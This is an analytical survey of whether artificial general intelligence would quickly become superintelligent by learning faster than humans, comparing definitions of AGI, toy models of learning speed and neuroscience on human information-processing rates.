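# Does general intelligence imply superintelligence? The argument from faster learning

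## What the argument says and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a person can. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Forecasters commonly treat these as two stages separated by a period of further research. Some people think that period would be short or nonexistent. They think an AGI would turn new perceptions into knowledge without the delays of a biological brain, so it would either be superintelligent at once or become so soon afterwards without any new inventions.

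Suppose a person and a machine both start work on Monday as dispatchers for a city water company, a job neither has done before. Each decides which crew to send to each reported leak or burst, and finds out some hours later whether the decision was good. Assume that they are equally good learners, meaning that both would draw the same lesson from the same incident. The person spends a week on the manual, tires by mid-afternoon, goes home to sleep and forgets some of what they learned. The machine finishes the manual in seconds, works through the night and forgets nothing. A hundred copies of it may have started the same job in a hundred cities that morning, and by evening each copy might know what all of them learned. According to the argument, the machine is well ahead by Friday, and the same gap will open in whatever job the two take up next.

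Learning here means integrating perceptions, which is changing what one knows or can do because of a new observation, in a way that lasts and is usable in other situations. A dispatcher has integrated the report of a burst pipe on Mill Street if, months later and on the other side of town, she sends crews to old iron pipes first whenever it freezes. Just sending a crew to Mill Street doesn't count. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, described learning that didn't last in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). A language model that was helping him write an essay picked up his taste after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but lost it when the session ended. In August 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still described lasting on-the-job learning as something to come.

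Authors also differ on how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks. They require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine that reached only expert level across a broad range of tasks would fall between the two definitions, though they grant that it could arguably be called a form of superintelligence.

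### Three ways to learn faster

People who make the argument often don't distinguish between processing speed, sample efficiency and pooled learning. A machine could have any one of these without the others.

Processing speed is how much computation a learner does per second of clock time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate the advantage a machine could have in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. So even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. It's not obvious that this estimate for thinking also applies to learning. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron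 fires, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that the crudest version of their model, in which the rules are hard-wired, couldn't learn at all.

Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that even a 10% difference in speed gives the faster mind more than an extra month every year. But extra hardware doesn't always increase speed. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which n processors speed up a task by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n) if a fraction f of it can run in parallel. If nine-tenths of the task can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it just under ten times faster. The surplus hardware may instead let a mind follow more trains of thought at once.

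Sample efficiency is how few observations a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The water company example held it equal by assumption. In practice it may not be: Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay in 2025, named it as one of two respects in which AI systems then learned worse than people from trial and error. (The other was judging reliably whether they had done something well.)

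Pooled learning means combining in one system what many copies of it have learned separately. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the standard illustration in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). A person who learns French can't download it to a friend, but a machine could pass what it had learned to billions of other machines.

A toy model helps to keep these apart. Let N be the number of observations a learner needs to become competent, r the number that one post supplies per day, p the number that one copy can work through per day, and k the number of copies. If pooling is perfect and no observation duplicates another, the time to competence in days is

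T = N / (k × min(r, p)).

Suppose a competent dispatcher needs to have seen 240 faults (N), and the city produces 12 a day (r). A person who can think properly about only 6 a day (p) takes 40 days. A single machine with unlimited processing speed takes 20, because it still has to wait for faults to occur. Doubling its sample efficiency would halve N and cut the time to 10 days. Without that doubling, a hundred copies in a hundred cities would need a fifth of a day. Faster processing raises p, which stops helping once p exceeds r, so the reduction in learning time in this example comes almost entirely from the copies.

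That argument depends heavily on the assumption of perfect pooling. In the Dwarkesh Podcast predictions, Patel separates updating one user's copy of a model from merging many updated copies back into the main one. He says merging may be the harder technical problem, though he expects someone to solve it eventually. Genewein and colleagues also note that watching someone else's experience can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. You can't always tell from a log of someone's choices and their results what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

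### The premises and who has held them

With these terms in place the argument has five premises.

1. An AGI can learn from perception whatever a person can.
2. Biology makes human learning slow; the difficulty of learning itself does not.
3. A machine would be free of the biological delays and would therefore learn more per day than a person.
4. The world supplies informative perceptions fast enough for this to matter.
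5. Learning faster adds up to superintelligence.

The argument needs all of these premises. If any dispatcher, human or machine, has to see 240 faults to learn the job, then removing biological limits cuts the machine's learning time from 40 days to 20 and no further. If faults are rare, thinking quickly between them helps little. And a machine could learn every existing job very quickly but stop improving once it matched the best people in each, because it would have no one left to learn from. The step from rate of learning to level of ability therefore needs its own premise.

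No single author appears to have set out all five together. They are reconstructed from pieces that different people wrote for different purposes. Perhaps the earliest explicit version comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, as Darrach (1970) quoted him in *Life* magazine in *Shaky, the first electronic person*. According to Darrach, Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. The machine would then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. The date was badly wrong, but the claim about what would happen once such a machine existed doesn't depend on it. Minsky gives no reason for the speed in the quotation, so later authors had to supply one.

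Kurzweil wrote that computers which reach human-level intelligence "will necessarily soar past it". His reason for "necessarily" was that they can pool what they learn, as in the French lesson. Sotala's survey is broader, covering hardware, self-improvement, co-operation between copies, and the handicaps of human minds. Sotala observes that a child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, while duplicating a trained digital mind takes little time and costs only the hardware to run it on. But Sotala is listing advantages, and doesn't derive superintelligence from faster learning alone.

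Steven Byrnes comes closest to defending the claim about general learning ability. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he observes that 8 billion people share basically one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can figure out how. An ordinary person can also learn to pilot a new remote-controlled robot within hours. Byrnes thinks a single AGI design could learn any job in the same way, without a separate research project for each. He doesn't expect today's language models to become such an AGI, and thinks it will probably come from a different kind of learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

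Genewein and colleagues give the fullest recent list of a digital learner's advantages over biological intelligence. Their table presents six that grow with more or faster computation. The right-hand column below, which relates each advantage to the toy model, was added for this report.

| Advantage | What it consists of | What it changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Language models already take in several books in seconds; with suitable sensors a machine could also interact with the world at high bandwidth | p, and to some extent r |
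| Internal processing speed | More computation allows longer or broader thinking in the same time | p |
| Working memory and memorization | Models already memorize large parts of the internet | N, indirectly: less forgetting means fewer repetitions |
| Substrate independence | A system can move to more powerful or more efficient hardware | p |
| Lossless replication | A copy keeps the memory state as well as the code | k |
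| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Copies can replay each other's experience or exchange the raw learning signal | k |

The table does not include the claim that a machine draws more from a single new observation than a person does. It therefore supports the claim that machines could take in and share more, but gives almost no evidence about how well they would integrate it. Genewein and colleagues also report Neil Lawrence's worry that machines may integrate information less well because they can communicate so much of it. People communicate through a very narrow channel, which forces them to build deep models and abstractions of the world and of each other. A machine with a wide channel may not need such abstractions and so may never form them. If Lawrence is right, high bandwidth could make integration worse, at least for what has to carry over to new situations. Genewein and colleagues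 think training on human data overcomes this to some degree, but leave open whether it does so enough. They conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems, but that diminishing returns or hard limits on computation may determine how far it gets.

### Superintelligent by definition, on arrival, or soon after

Someone who accepts the premises could still draw three different conclusions from them.

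One reading is that AGI is superintelligent by definition. When Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, head of the company Safe Superintelligence, in November 2025, Sutskever remarked that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He hoped to build a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who doesn't know very much. Patel suggested that superintelligence would then be a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows how to do them all, and Sutskever agreed. On this usage, an AGI counts as superintelligent from its first day, whatever it can do at that point.

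A bolder conclusion is that AGI would be superintelligent on arrival in ability as well as in name. Greenblatt argues for this quantitatively in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He put the computation in a human lifetime at maybe 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations before long, which is about three thousand lifetimes' worth. If a system matched the best human learners in sample efficiency and used about as much computation as a brain does, existing hardware would make it vastly superhuman more or less immediately. Greenblatt is cautious about the second condition, because learning from few examples may take a great deal of computation, which would make the jump slower.

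The third conclusion is that the machine arrives at roughly human level and becomes superintelligent soon after, by learning, with no new invention. Patel holds this view. He pictures copies of one model spread through the economy, each learning a different job, with all their learning flowing back into a single system that can eventually do every job. He thinks that system would be functionally superintelligent. Sutskever replied that very rapid economic growth was possible, but that the world is big and its "stuff moves at a different speed". According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on the subject, superintelligence could come shortly after human level, though the site's reasons include the ability of AI systems to modify themselves as well as copying and speed.

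These conclusions differ in what evidence could refute them. No observation could refute a definition. An AGI that performed like an ordinary new employee in its first week would refute the claim about arrival. Refuting the claim about "soon after" would require such machines to remain near human level even after working for a good while and pooling what they learned.

This argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the design of AI systems and each generation helps to build the next. The statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010 wrote well-known accounts of that process. In Sotala's example, an AGI improves its pattern recognition, notices inefficiencies in itself that it had missed before, corrects them, and uses the freed processing time to find more. The water company's dispatcher, by contrast, runs the same learning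 algorithm on Friday as on Monday but knows more. The two routes can combine, since a machine that learns any job quickly could learn AI research, and Patel raises that possibility alongside his own argument. Byrnes's position in *Foom & Doom 1* is somewhere in between. He expects a sharp takeoff without recursive self-improvement, but allows for up to 30 person-years of further research between the first impressive results and superintelligence. The distinction affects which objections apply. If AI research ran into steeply diminishing returns, a self-improving machine would stall, but the dispatcher would keep learning more about its job.

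## Whether the definition of AGI already settles the question

The claim that AGI is superintelligent by definition needs none of the five premises, or any evidence about how fast brains learn, because on this view a machine that fell short of superintelligence wouldn't count as an AGI. Whether the claim is right depends on how AGI is defined. Sutskever's remark that a human being is not an AGI assumes a strict definition, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has built an argument on the same idea.

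### Yampolskiy's argument from generality

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that announces a human-level AI and invites you to test it. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize your phone number, and it fails at both. The company replies that most people would fail too, so you should expect a human-level machine to fail.

Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. People don't meet this standard. One of his examples comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and the brain's wiring relies on their arrangement. If a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order, the brain would still receive all the information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The scrambling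 wouldn't affect a learner with no built-in expectations about which fibres belong together. A later version of the paper, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021), adds a remark by the mathematician Richard Hamming: dogs can smell odours that we can't, so perhaps there are also thoughts we can't think.

It's hard to prove that no person could ever learn a given task, so Yampolskiy suggests estimating how long an average person would need at human processing speed. If that is more than 120 years, a very optimistic lifespan, the task is beyond people even if a computer could learn it in seconds. His argument is related to the one about faster learning, because a large enough difference in speed affects what a learner can master in a lifetime, as well as how soon.

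Yampolskiy concludes that "HLAI ≤ AGI = SAI", where HLAI is human-level AI and SAI is superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes superintelligences that work like a faster human, like a large group of humans, or in ways no human can. Yampolskiy thinks an AGI could be all of these, so he treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. On this view, the long debate about how quickly one would follow the other is over, because AGI is superintelligence by definition.

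Whether the definition settles the question depends on what it means to learn something. A machine that could learn every learnable subject, but only to the standard of a mediocre professional, would have a wider range than any person. It still wouldn't be superintelligent, because the best people would beat it at everything people do. If learning something means reaching the level of whichever agent is best at it, then a general agent has to match the best chess program at chess and the best surgeon at diagnosis. Such a machine would be superintelligent once it had learned everything it could. Yampolskiy seems to use this stronger meaning, since he describes a true AGI as a superset of all possible narrow AI systems.

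But few people who forecast AGI mean anything so strong. Yampolskiy concedes that an AGI restricted to the domains and capacity of human experts is just human-level AI (HLAI). In his terms, a machine that can do roughly what a person can do is therefore an HLAI, and how long it would take to get from there to AGI is still an open question. His definitions put the uncertain interval between HLAI and AGI instead of between AGI and superintelligence, but they don't shorten it.

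In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) defines superintelligent machines as the subset of intelligent machines that far surpass every human in every intellectual domain. He argues that if AGI is possible, then superintelligence almost surely is too. This claim is weaker than Yampolskiy's, and it allows for AGIs that are not superintelligent.

### Where other authors set the bar

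Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure and how much of it they require. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects sample definitions going back to 1997, when Mark Gubrud wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports from December 2024, its agreement with Microsoft counts AGI as achieved only when OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

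The AI policy researcher Helen Toner lists several more definitions in a 2026 essay. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Toner thinks these differences mattered little while machines were far from meeting any of the definitions. Since then the abilities of AI systems have proved very uneven, so a machine could meet one definition long before another. She notes that serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

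*Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who has speculated that some current models are already a kind of AGI. She pointed out that Anthropic's model Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers. Someone who uses "AGI" this way isn't claiming that Claude is superintelligent.

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* defines AGI as performing at the level of the median person and superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts, which leaves a gap between them. Genewein and colleagues limit those experts to the technology of 2010 because people with better tools can do more, and the standard would otherwise rise as technology improved. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work. The researchers also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large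 group of people could add nothing to its performance, but decided against this, partly because it could set the bar much higher.

The report bases both terms on a scale that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of its authors, had proposed earlier. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is its average performance across every task that a computer could in principle simulate, each with its own way of awarding points. Tasks with shorter descriptions count for more. Nobody can calculate this score, but it gives a meaning to the idea that one agent is more generally intelligent than another.

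The scale is continuous and doesn't mark human level or the start of superintelligence, so people have to choose where those lie. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. AIXI is probably the closest thing in the literature to Yampolskiy's fully general agent, and Genewein and colleagues rank it above superintelligence. AIXI is therefore superintelligent by definition, but it is incomputable, so real machines can only approximate it.

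Averaging over all possible tasks can give strange results. Yampolskiy used the same measure to argue that a single agent combining the narrow AI systems of 2020 would outscore any individual person, although it couldn't have held down an ordinary job. Genewein and colleagues mention restricting the set to tasks of current and future human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the Legg-Hutter and Chollet measures are highly subjective because they treat intelligence as a property of software. Software can only act on the world through something that interprets it, so the same program might score well or badly depending on the interpreter.

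### Ten abilities and one human level

A small example shows how much depends on the rule for combining abilities. Suppose a test measures ten abilities, and a score of 1 is the level of a typical person. A machine scores

0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

Its median score is 1. If an AGI only has to reach human level on the median ability, which is close to Genewein and colleagues' requirement of human level on most tasks, this machine qualifies. It is still worse than a typical person at three things, in one case four times worse. Now suppose that all its abilities double every year. After two years the scores are

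1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64.

If an AGI must match humans in every ability, this machine has only now qualified, because its weakest ability has just reached 1, the human level. Its other nine abilities are already between 2 and 64 times human level.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, describes a family of rules that includes some less extreme ones. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the overall score is

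M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, so a high score in one ability can offset a low score in another. As p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single very low score greatly lowers. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati prefers to average the results for p between −1 and 1, arguing that a severe weakness in memory or reasoning holds back everything else. On that measure GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24%.

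The next table applies five rules to the same imaginary machine as it grows. Each row describes the machine when it first counts as an AGI under one of the rules.

| What has to reach 1 | Years after the first row | Abilities below human level | At human level | Above it | Strongest ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Geometric mean | 1.2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10.6 |
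| Median | 1.8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.0 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 19.1 |
| Weakest ability | 3.8 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 64 |

The machine becomes an AGI under the ordinary average when it is still worse than a typical person at seven things out of ten. Under the weakest-ability rule, it becomes one almost four years later, when it closely resembles a superintelligence. Anyone who uses the weakest-ability rule will therefore tend to find a short interval between AGI and superintelligence, because they start measuring later.

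The strict rule doesn't guarantee superintelligence. The example assumed that all the machine's abilities grow evenly. If the developers had worked only on the weak abilities, the machine could have met the rule with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and would then be no better than a typical person at six of the ten abilities. The rule also compares the machine only with a typical person, while a superintelligence has to greatly exceed the best people. If the best person scores 3 in every ability, the evenly grown machine beats the best person in only seven. So superintelligence follows from the strict rule only if the machine's abilities are very uneven and its strong ones keep improving while the weak ones catch up, and a definition can't establish that either is true.

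The strict rule also has a practical drawback, because the last ability to reach human level may be unimportant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that an AI system could be a national security concern and still not qualify as an AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. The paper recommends watching a few dangerous capabilities instead, such as cyberattack and expert-level virology.

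The definitions can now be sorted by whether they make an AGI superintelligent.

| Definition of AGI | Is an AGI superintelligent by definition? |
|---|---|
| Can learn anything any other agent can learn (Yampolskiy) | Yes, if learning includes reaching the best agent's level and the machine has done the learning |
| Has all the cognitive capabilities humans have (Hassabis) | No, but a machine with uneven abilities might be far above human level in most of them by then |
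| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No; it is better than people at most paid work, but perhaps only slightly, and may be worse at the rest |
| Median human level on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | No; some abilities may be below human level |
| Efficiently acquires new skills outside its training data (Chollet) | No; it describes how the system learns and sets no level of skill |
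| Can generate $100 billion in profits (reported OpenAI agreement) | No; a system could earn this with a narrow range of abilities |

Chollet's definition best fits the argument from faster learning. An AGI in his sense might know very little on its first day, like Sutskever's 15-year-old, and anyone who thinks it will become superintelligent has to explain how.

### Could an AGI match a person exactly?

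A sceptic can also use the definition to argue that AGI does not imply superintelligence. If an AGI is equivalent to a human, it is by definition no better than a human at any given task. "Human-equivalent" covers dull people as well as geniuses, and the first such machines might well be dull. Running on a computer would not automatically give the machine the computer's abilities, just as a program doesn't gain access to a database because both are stored on the same disk. Someone would have to build the connection, and the machine might have to translate its thoughts into language, a slow process, before another program could use them.

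The obvious reply is that an AGI is very unlikely to match people exactly in every skill, unless it simulates a particular human brain. People are terrible at some things, such as arithmetic, and there is no reason to expect a machine with a different design to be terrible at the same ones. An AGI should at least be able to do what a person with a computer can do, and could probably do it faster, since a person has to type and then read the answer off a screen.

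The sceptic is right that access to the computer isn't automatic. Early language models often got multiplications like 317 × 913 wrong, although the chips they ran on could do billions of multiplications a second. Models that can write and run a short program easily get the right answer, 289,421, but engineers had to give them that ability. Giving it to a machine is much easier than giving it to a person, so the need for this work delays the machine's advantage more than it removes it. The argument from the word "equivalent" is weaker. It works only if equivalence means equality in every skill, in which case almost no machine will ever be an AGI. If it means equality overall, the machine will be better than people at some things and worse at others.

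Fox considers whether the strengths and weaknesses could cancel out permanently, so that for every activity like chess, where machines dominate, there is another, like perception, where people do. He thinks this gets harder to defend as machines overtake people in more domains. He also thinks it rests on a parochial picture of intelligence, with a mouse at one end of the scale and Einstein at the other. On a scale that covered all possible minds, Einstein and an ordinary person might be almost indistinguishable. But this doesn't show that any particular AGI would pass both quickly, since human and machine weaknesses may need different amounts of work to fix.

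### Does the argument need a single line?

So far the comparison has relied on scores that fit on a common scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that any such scale measures general intelligence. They build on a critique by Susan Schneider, also a philosopher, and like her they reject the idea that AI progresses along a line from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence.

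Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine that behaves like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. She argues that AI needn't pass through this stage before reaching superintelligence. Today's chatbots already read and recall far more than any person, so developers would have to make them worse at some things to turn them into strict AGIs. She calls chatbots like these savant systems because they are superhuman in some respects and deficient in others. People who don't worry about superintelligence until a machine acts just like them may be unprepared for it.

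A defender of the line could accept all this. Two hikers can climb a mountain by different paths, and each still has to pass the three-quarter mark. Similarly, a machine could reach human level overall with an unusual mix of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that there is no well-defined summit and no three-quarter mark. To get a single number, someone has to divide cognition into types of task, give each a weight, and choose a formula for combining them. One model might give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible would give it a very different number. They don't think IQ tests solve the problem. Even if the puzzles predict wider abilities in people, they needn't do so in a machine, and language models that score above the human average clearly lack some of the other abilities that usually go with such a score.

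Under the five rules in the table, the same machine reaches human level at dates almost four years apart, which illustrates their point. Their objection also applies to graphs that show intelligence rising exponentially past human level, because the vertical axis has no agreed meaning. If they are right, the question "How long after AGI will superintelligence come?" has no answer until someone specifies which abilities matter.

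The argument from faster learning does not need the line. One can compare a machine with the best people one ability at a time and call it superintelligent if it is far ahead in nearly all of them. This requires a list of abilities, but no weights and no total. "Nearly all" is still somewhat arbitrary, since a translation program wins hundreds of comparisons if every language counts as a separate ability, but only one if translation counts as a single ability. This matters little for a machine that is ahead in everything on any reasonable list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that a hypothetical superintelligence with no significant deficits compared to humans would not be a savant system. So far, then, they have given a reason to reword the argument.

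They also expect people to go on outperforming machines at some things, even when the machines are extremely capable at most others, because AI systems have a different architecture from ours. This prediction would be more damaging if true. Part of their evidence is that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, and the classifier then mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this as a sign that different minds have different blind spots. They don't think it shows that the classifier is stupid, since people are fooled by optical illusions that might seem ridiculous to another kind of mind.

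Fast learning could fix some of these weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mostly describe what machines can do at a given moment, while the argument is about how quickly a machine could acquire what it lacks. A water company's AI dispatcher that judged pressure readings badly on Monday could practise on them all night. But practice doesn't fix every weakness. A person who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion and knows they are equally long still sees one as longer. If some of a machine's blind spots are like that, it will keep them however fast it learns, and for the tasks they affect, it will be false that an AGI can learn from perception whatever a person can, as the argument assumes.

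## Why people learn slowly from what they perceive

Suppose the machine has no blind spots that matter for its job. The argument then assumes that human learning is slow because of biology, not because learning is inherently difficult. Brains are slow compared with electronics, but some of the time they take may go into work that any good learner, including a machine, would have to do.

### From the screen to a lasting memory

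When the report of the burst pipe on Mill Street appears on the human dispatcher's screen during a freeze, signals from her eyes reach the visual cortex, at the back of her brain, in less than a tenth of a second. Recognition follows quickly. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and two colleagues showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to react if they saw an animal. The volunteers' brain activity differed between photographs with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds, although they took nearly half a second to respond.

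Reading the report takes longer. She needs ten seconds to read 40 words at 238 words a minute, the speed Xie and Alanwar (2026) give for non-fiction in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on human cognitive limits, lists three more bottlenecks. People can miss something that appears just after another thing they were looking for, they can hold only a few items in mind, and they have trouble starting a second response while still choosing the first.

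These delays slow the dispatcher's reactions but have little effect on how soon she learns. If the city has 12 faults a day, reacting half a second sooner to each would save her six seconds a day. Removing the reading time as well would save two minutes. Learning can also make up for slow reactions. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits on the performance* describes a computer model of balance in which a 70-kilogram animal takes about 0.6 seconds to recover from a push if it has to sense and correct its errors, but only about 0.3 seconds if it can use a movement planned in advance.

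Making a lesson last takes much longer. The synapses, or connections, between the dispatcher's neurons begin to change within seconds or minutes of her reading the report. Many of these changes fade over the next few hours unless the neurons make new proteins to stabilize them. Animals on drugs that block protein production can often learn a task and still perform it an hour later, but forget it within a day or so.

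Consolidation, the gradual process that makes a memory more permanent, continues over nights and weeks and possibly years. During this time many memories come to depend less on the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, and more on the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The best-known evidence comes from Henry Molaison, an epilepsy patient who had much of his hippocampus surgically removed on both sides in 1953. Afterwards he could still hold a conversation and respond normally to what he saw, but he forgot new facts and events within minutes. He remembered his childhood but had lost many memories from the years just before the operation. His case shows that someone can react at an ordinary speed while learning almost no new facts.

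### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from most of a century and concluded that people process information at about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Calculating the rate from the number of keys on the keyboard would greatly overstate it, because typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random characters.

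Competitions provide some of the other figures.

| Activity | What the person takes in or produces | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

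The card champion has to remember the order of the cards for five minutes, much longer than the cube solver has to remember the cube, but takes in information at a similar rate. So the need to store what they see doesn't seem to limit how fast these people take it in. Zheng and Meister list higher rates for a few ordinary activities: 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects.

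The senses supply far more than this. Each of the eye's colour-sensitive cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has six million of them, which makes 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second to the brain. Zheng and Meister compare the 1.6 billion figure with human behaviour and estimate that people act on about one bit in every hundred million.

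A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, so slow neurons don't explain this. Zheng and Meister also reject the idea that the brain needs huge numbers of neurons to average out noise, because one fibre of the optic nerve can signal an event to within a millisecond, and a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as precisely as the monkey can. They think much of the gap arises because the senses process many things in parallel while deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. Meister told Scientific American that our inability to think many thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about". He and Zheng tentatively suggest that it evolved because the first brains steered a single body towards food, and a body can move in only one direction at a time.

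The body may also set the brain's pace. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume but have rhythms of similar frequency. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles are the reason. Muscles contract using similar proteins in all mammals, so commands have to reach them on a similar timescale however large the brain is. If either explanation is right, a machine needn't have the same limit, but neither has much direct evidence.

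### What the figure leaves out

Zheng and Meister's figure measures how fast people make choices that affect the outcome of a task. Jiang uses the Rubik's cube to show how much the figure excludes. Turning one face counts as a single choice, although the solver must position several fingers, adjust their grip and correct small errors by touch. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) had already criticized the standard way of measuring movement on similar grounds, because it ignores most of what a body with 640 muscles can do.

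The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied to Zheng and Meister in a 2025 comment. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, they accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate cognition but deny that it holds for the unconscious control of movement. They think this control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person processes. Sauerbrei had told The New York Times in 2024 that he found the case convincing for conscious tasks.

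Estimates for conscious tasks still vary. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity of cognitive control, which selects what reaches the conscious mind, at 3 to 4 bits per second. *Vision* (2025) puts the bottleneck in seeing at about 100 bits per second. Even the highest estimate is ten million times below what the eyes take in, so the claim of a very low rate holds up for deliberate thought, but not for human behaviour as a whole.

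Neither claim is about learning in the sense that matters here, since a champion who memorizes a deck of cards has learned nothing that would help with another deck. Zheng and Meister do estimate how much a person could learn in a lifetime. Someone who stored 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, while the brain's synapses could hold at most about 50 terabytes. This suggests that lack of storage space isn't why people learn slowly. But the lifetime estimate is only right if unconscious learning adds little. If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right about movement, someone learning to ride a bicycle may acquire a good deal of information without deliberately thinking about it.

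Zheng and Meister's best evidence that unconscious learning adds little comes from kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a world where the orientations of lines spanned only about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, which amounts to learning log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. At 10 bits per second, this would take about 0.2 seconds, but the kittens had to look at stripes for far longer. Learning can require a lot of experience even when the lesson contains little information, so we can't calculate how long it takes by dividing the lesson's information content by 10 bits per second.

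The figure also matters little for the water company after the first morning. A 40-word fault report contains roughly 200 bits, so a person could take in 12 of them, or 2,400 bits, within four minutes. A 100,000-word manual would take the dispatcher about seven hours to read, so a machine's faster reading gives it a real advantage on the first morning. After that, most of what there is to learn comes from the faults.

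### Slowness that protects old knowledge

People may learn slowly partly because slow learning protects what they already know. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed a theory of complementary learning systems to explain why a brain would keep memories in two stores and gradually transfer knowledge from one to the other.

The hippocampus, the fast store, can record the Mill Street burst after one exposure. It uses a pattern of active neurons that overlaps little with the patterns for other events, so storing one event leaves memories of others mostly intact. But because the patterns are so separate, the dispatcher can learn little about other streets from the record of Mill Street.

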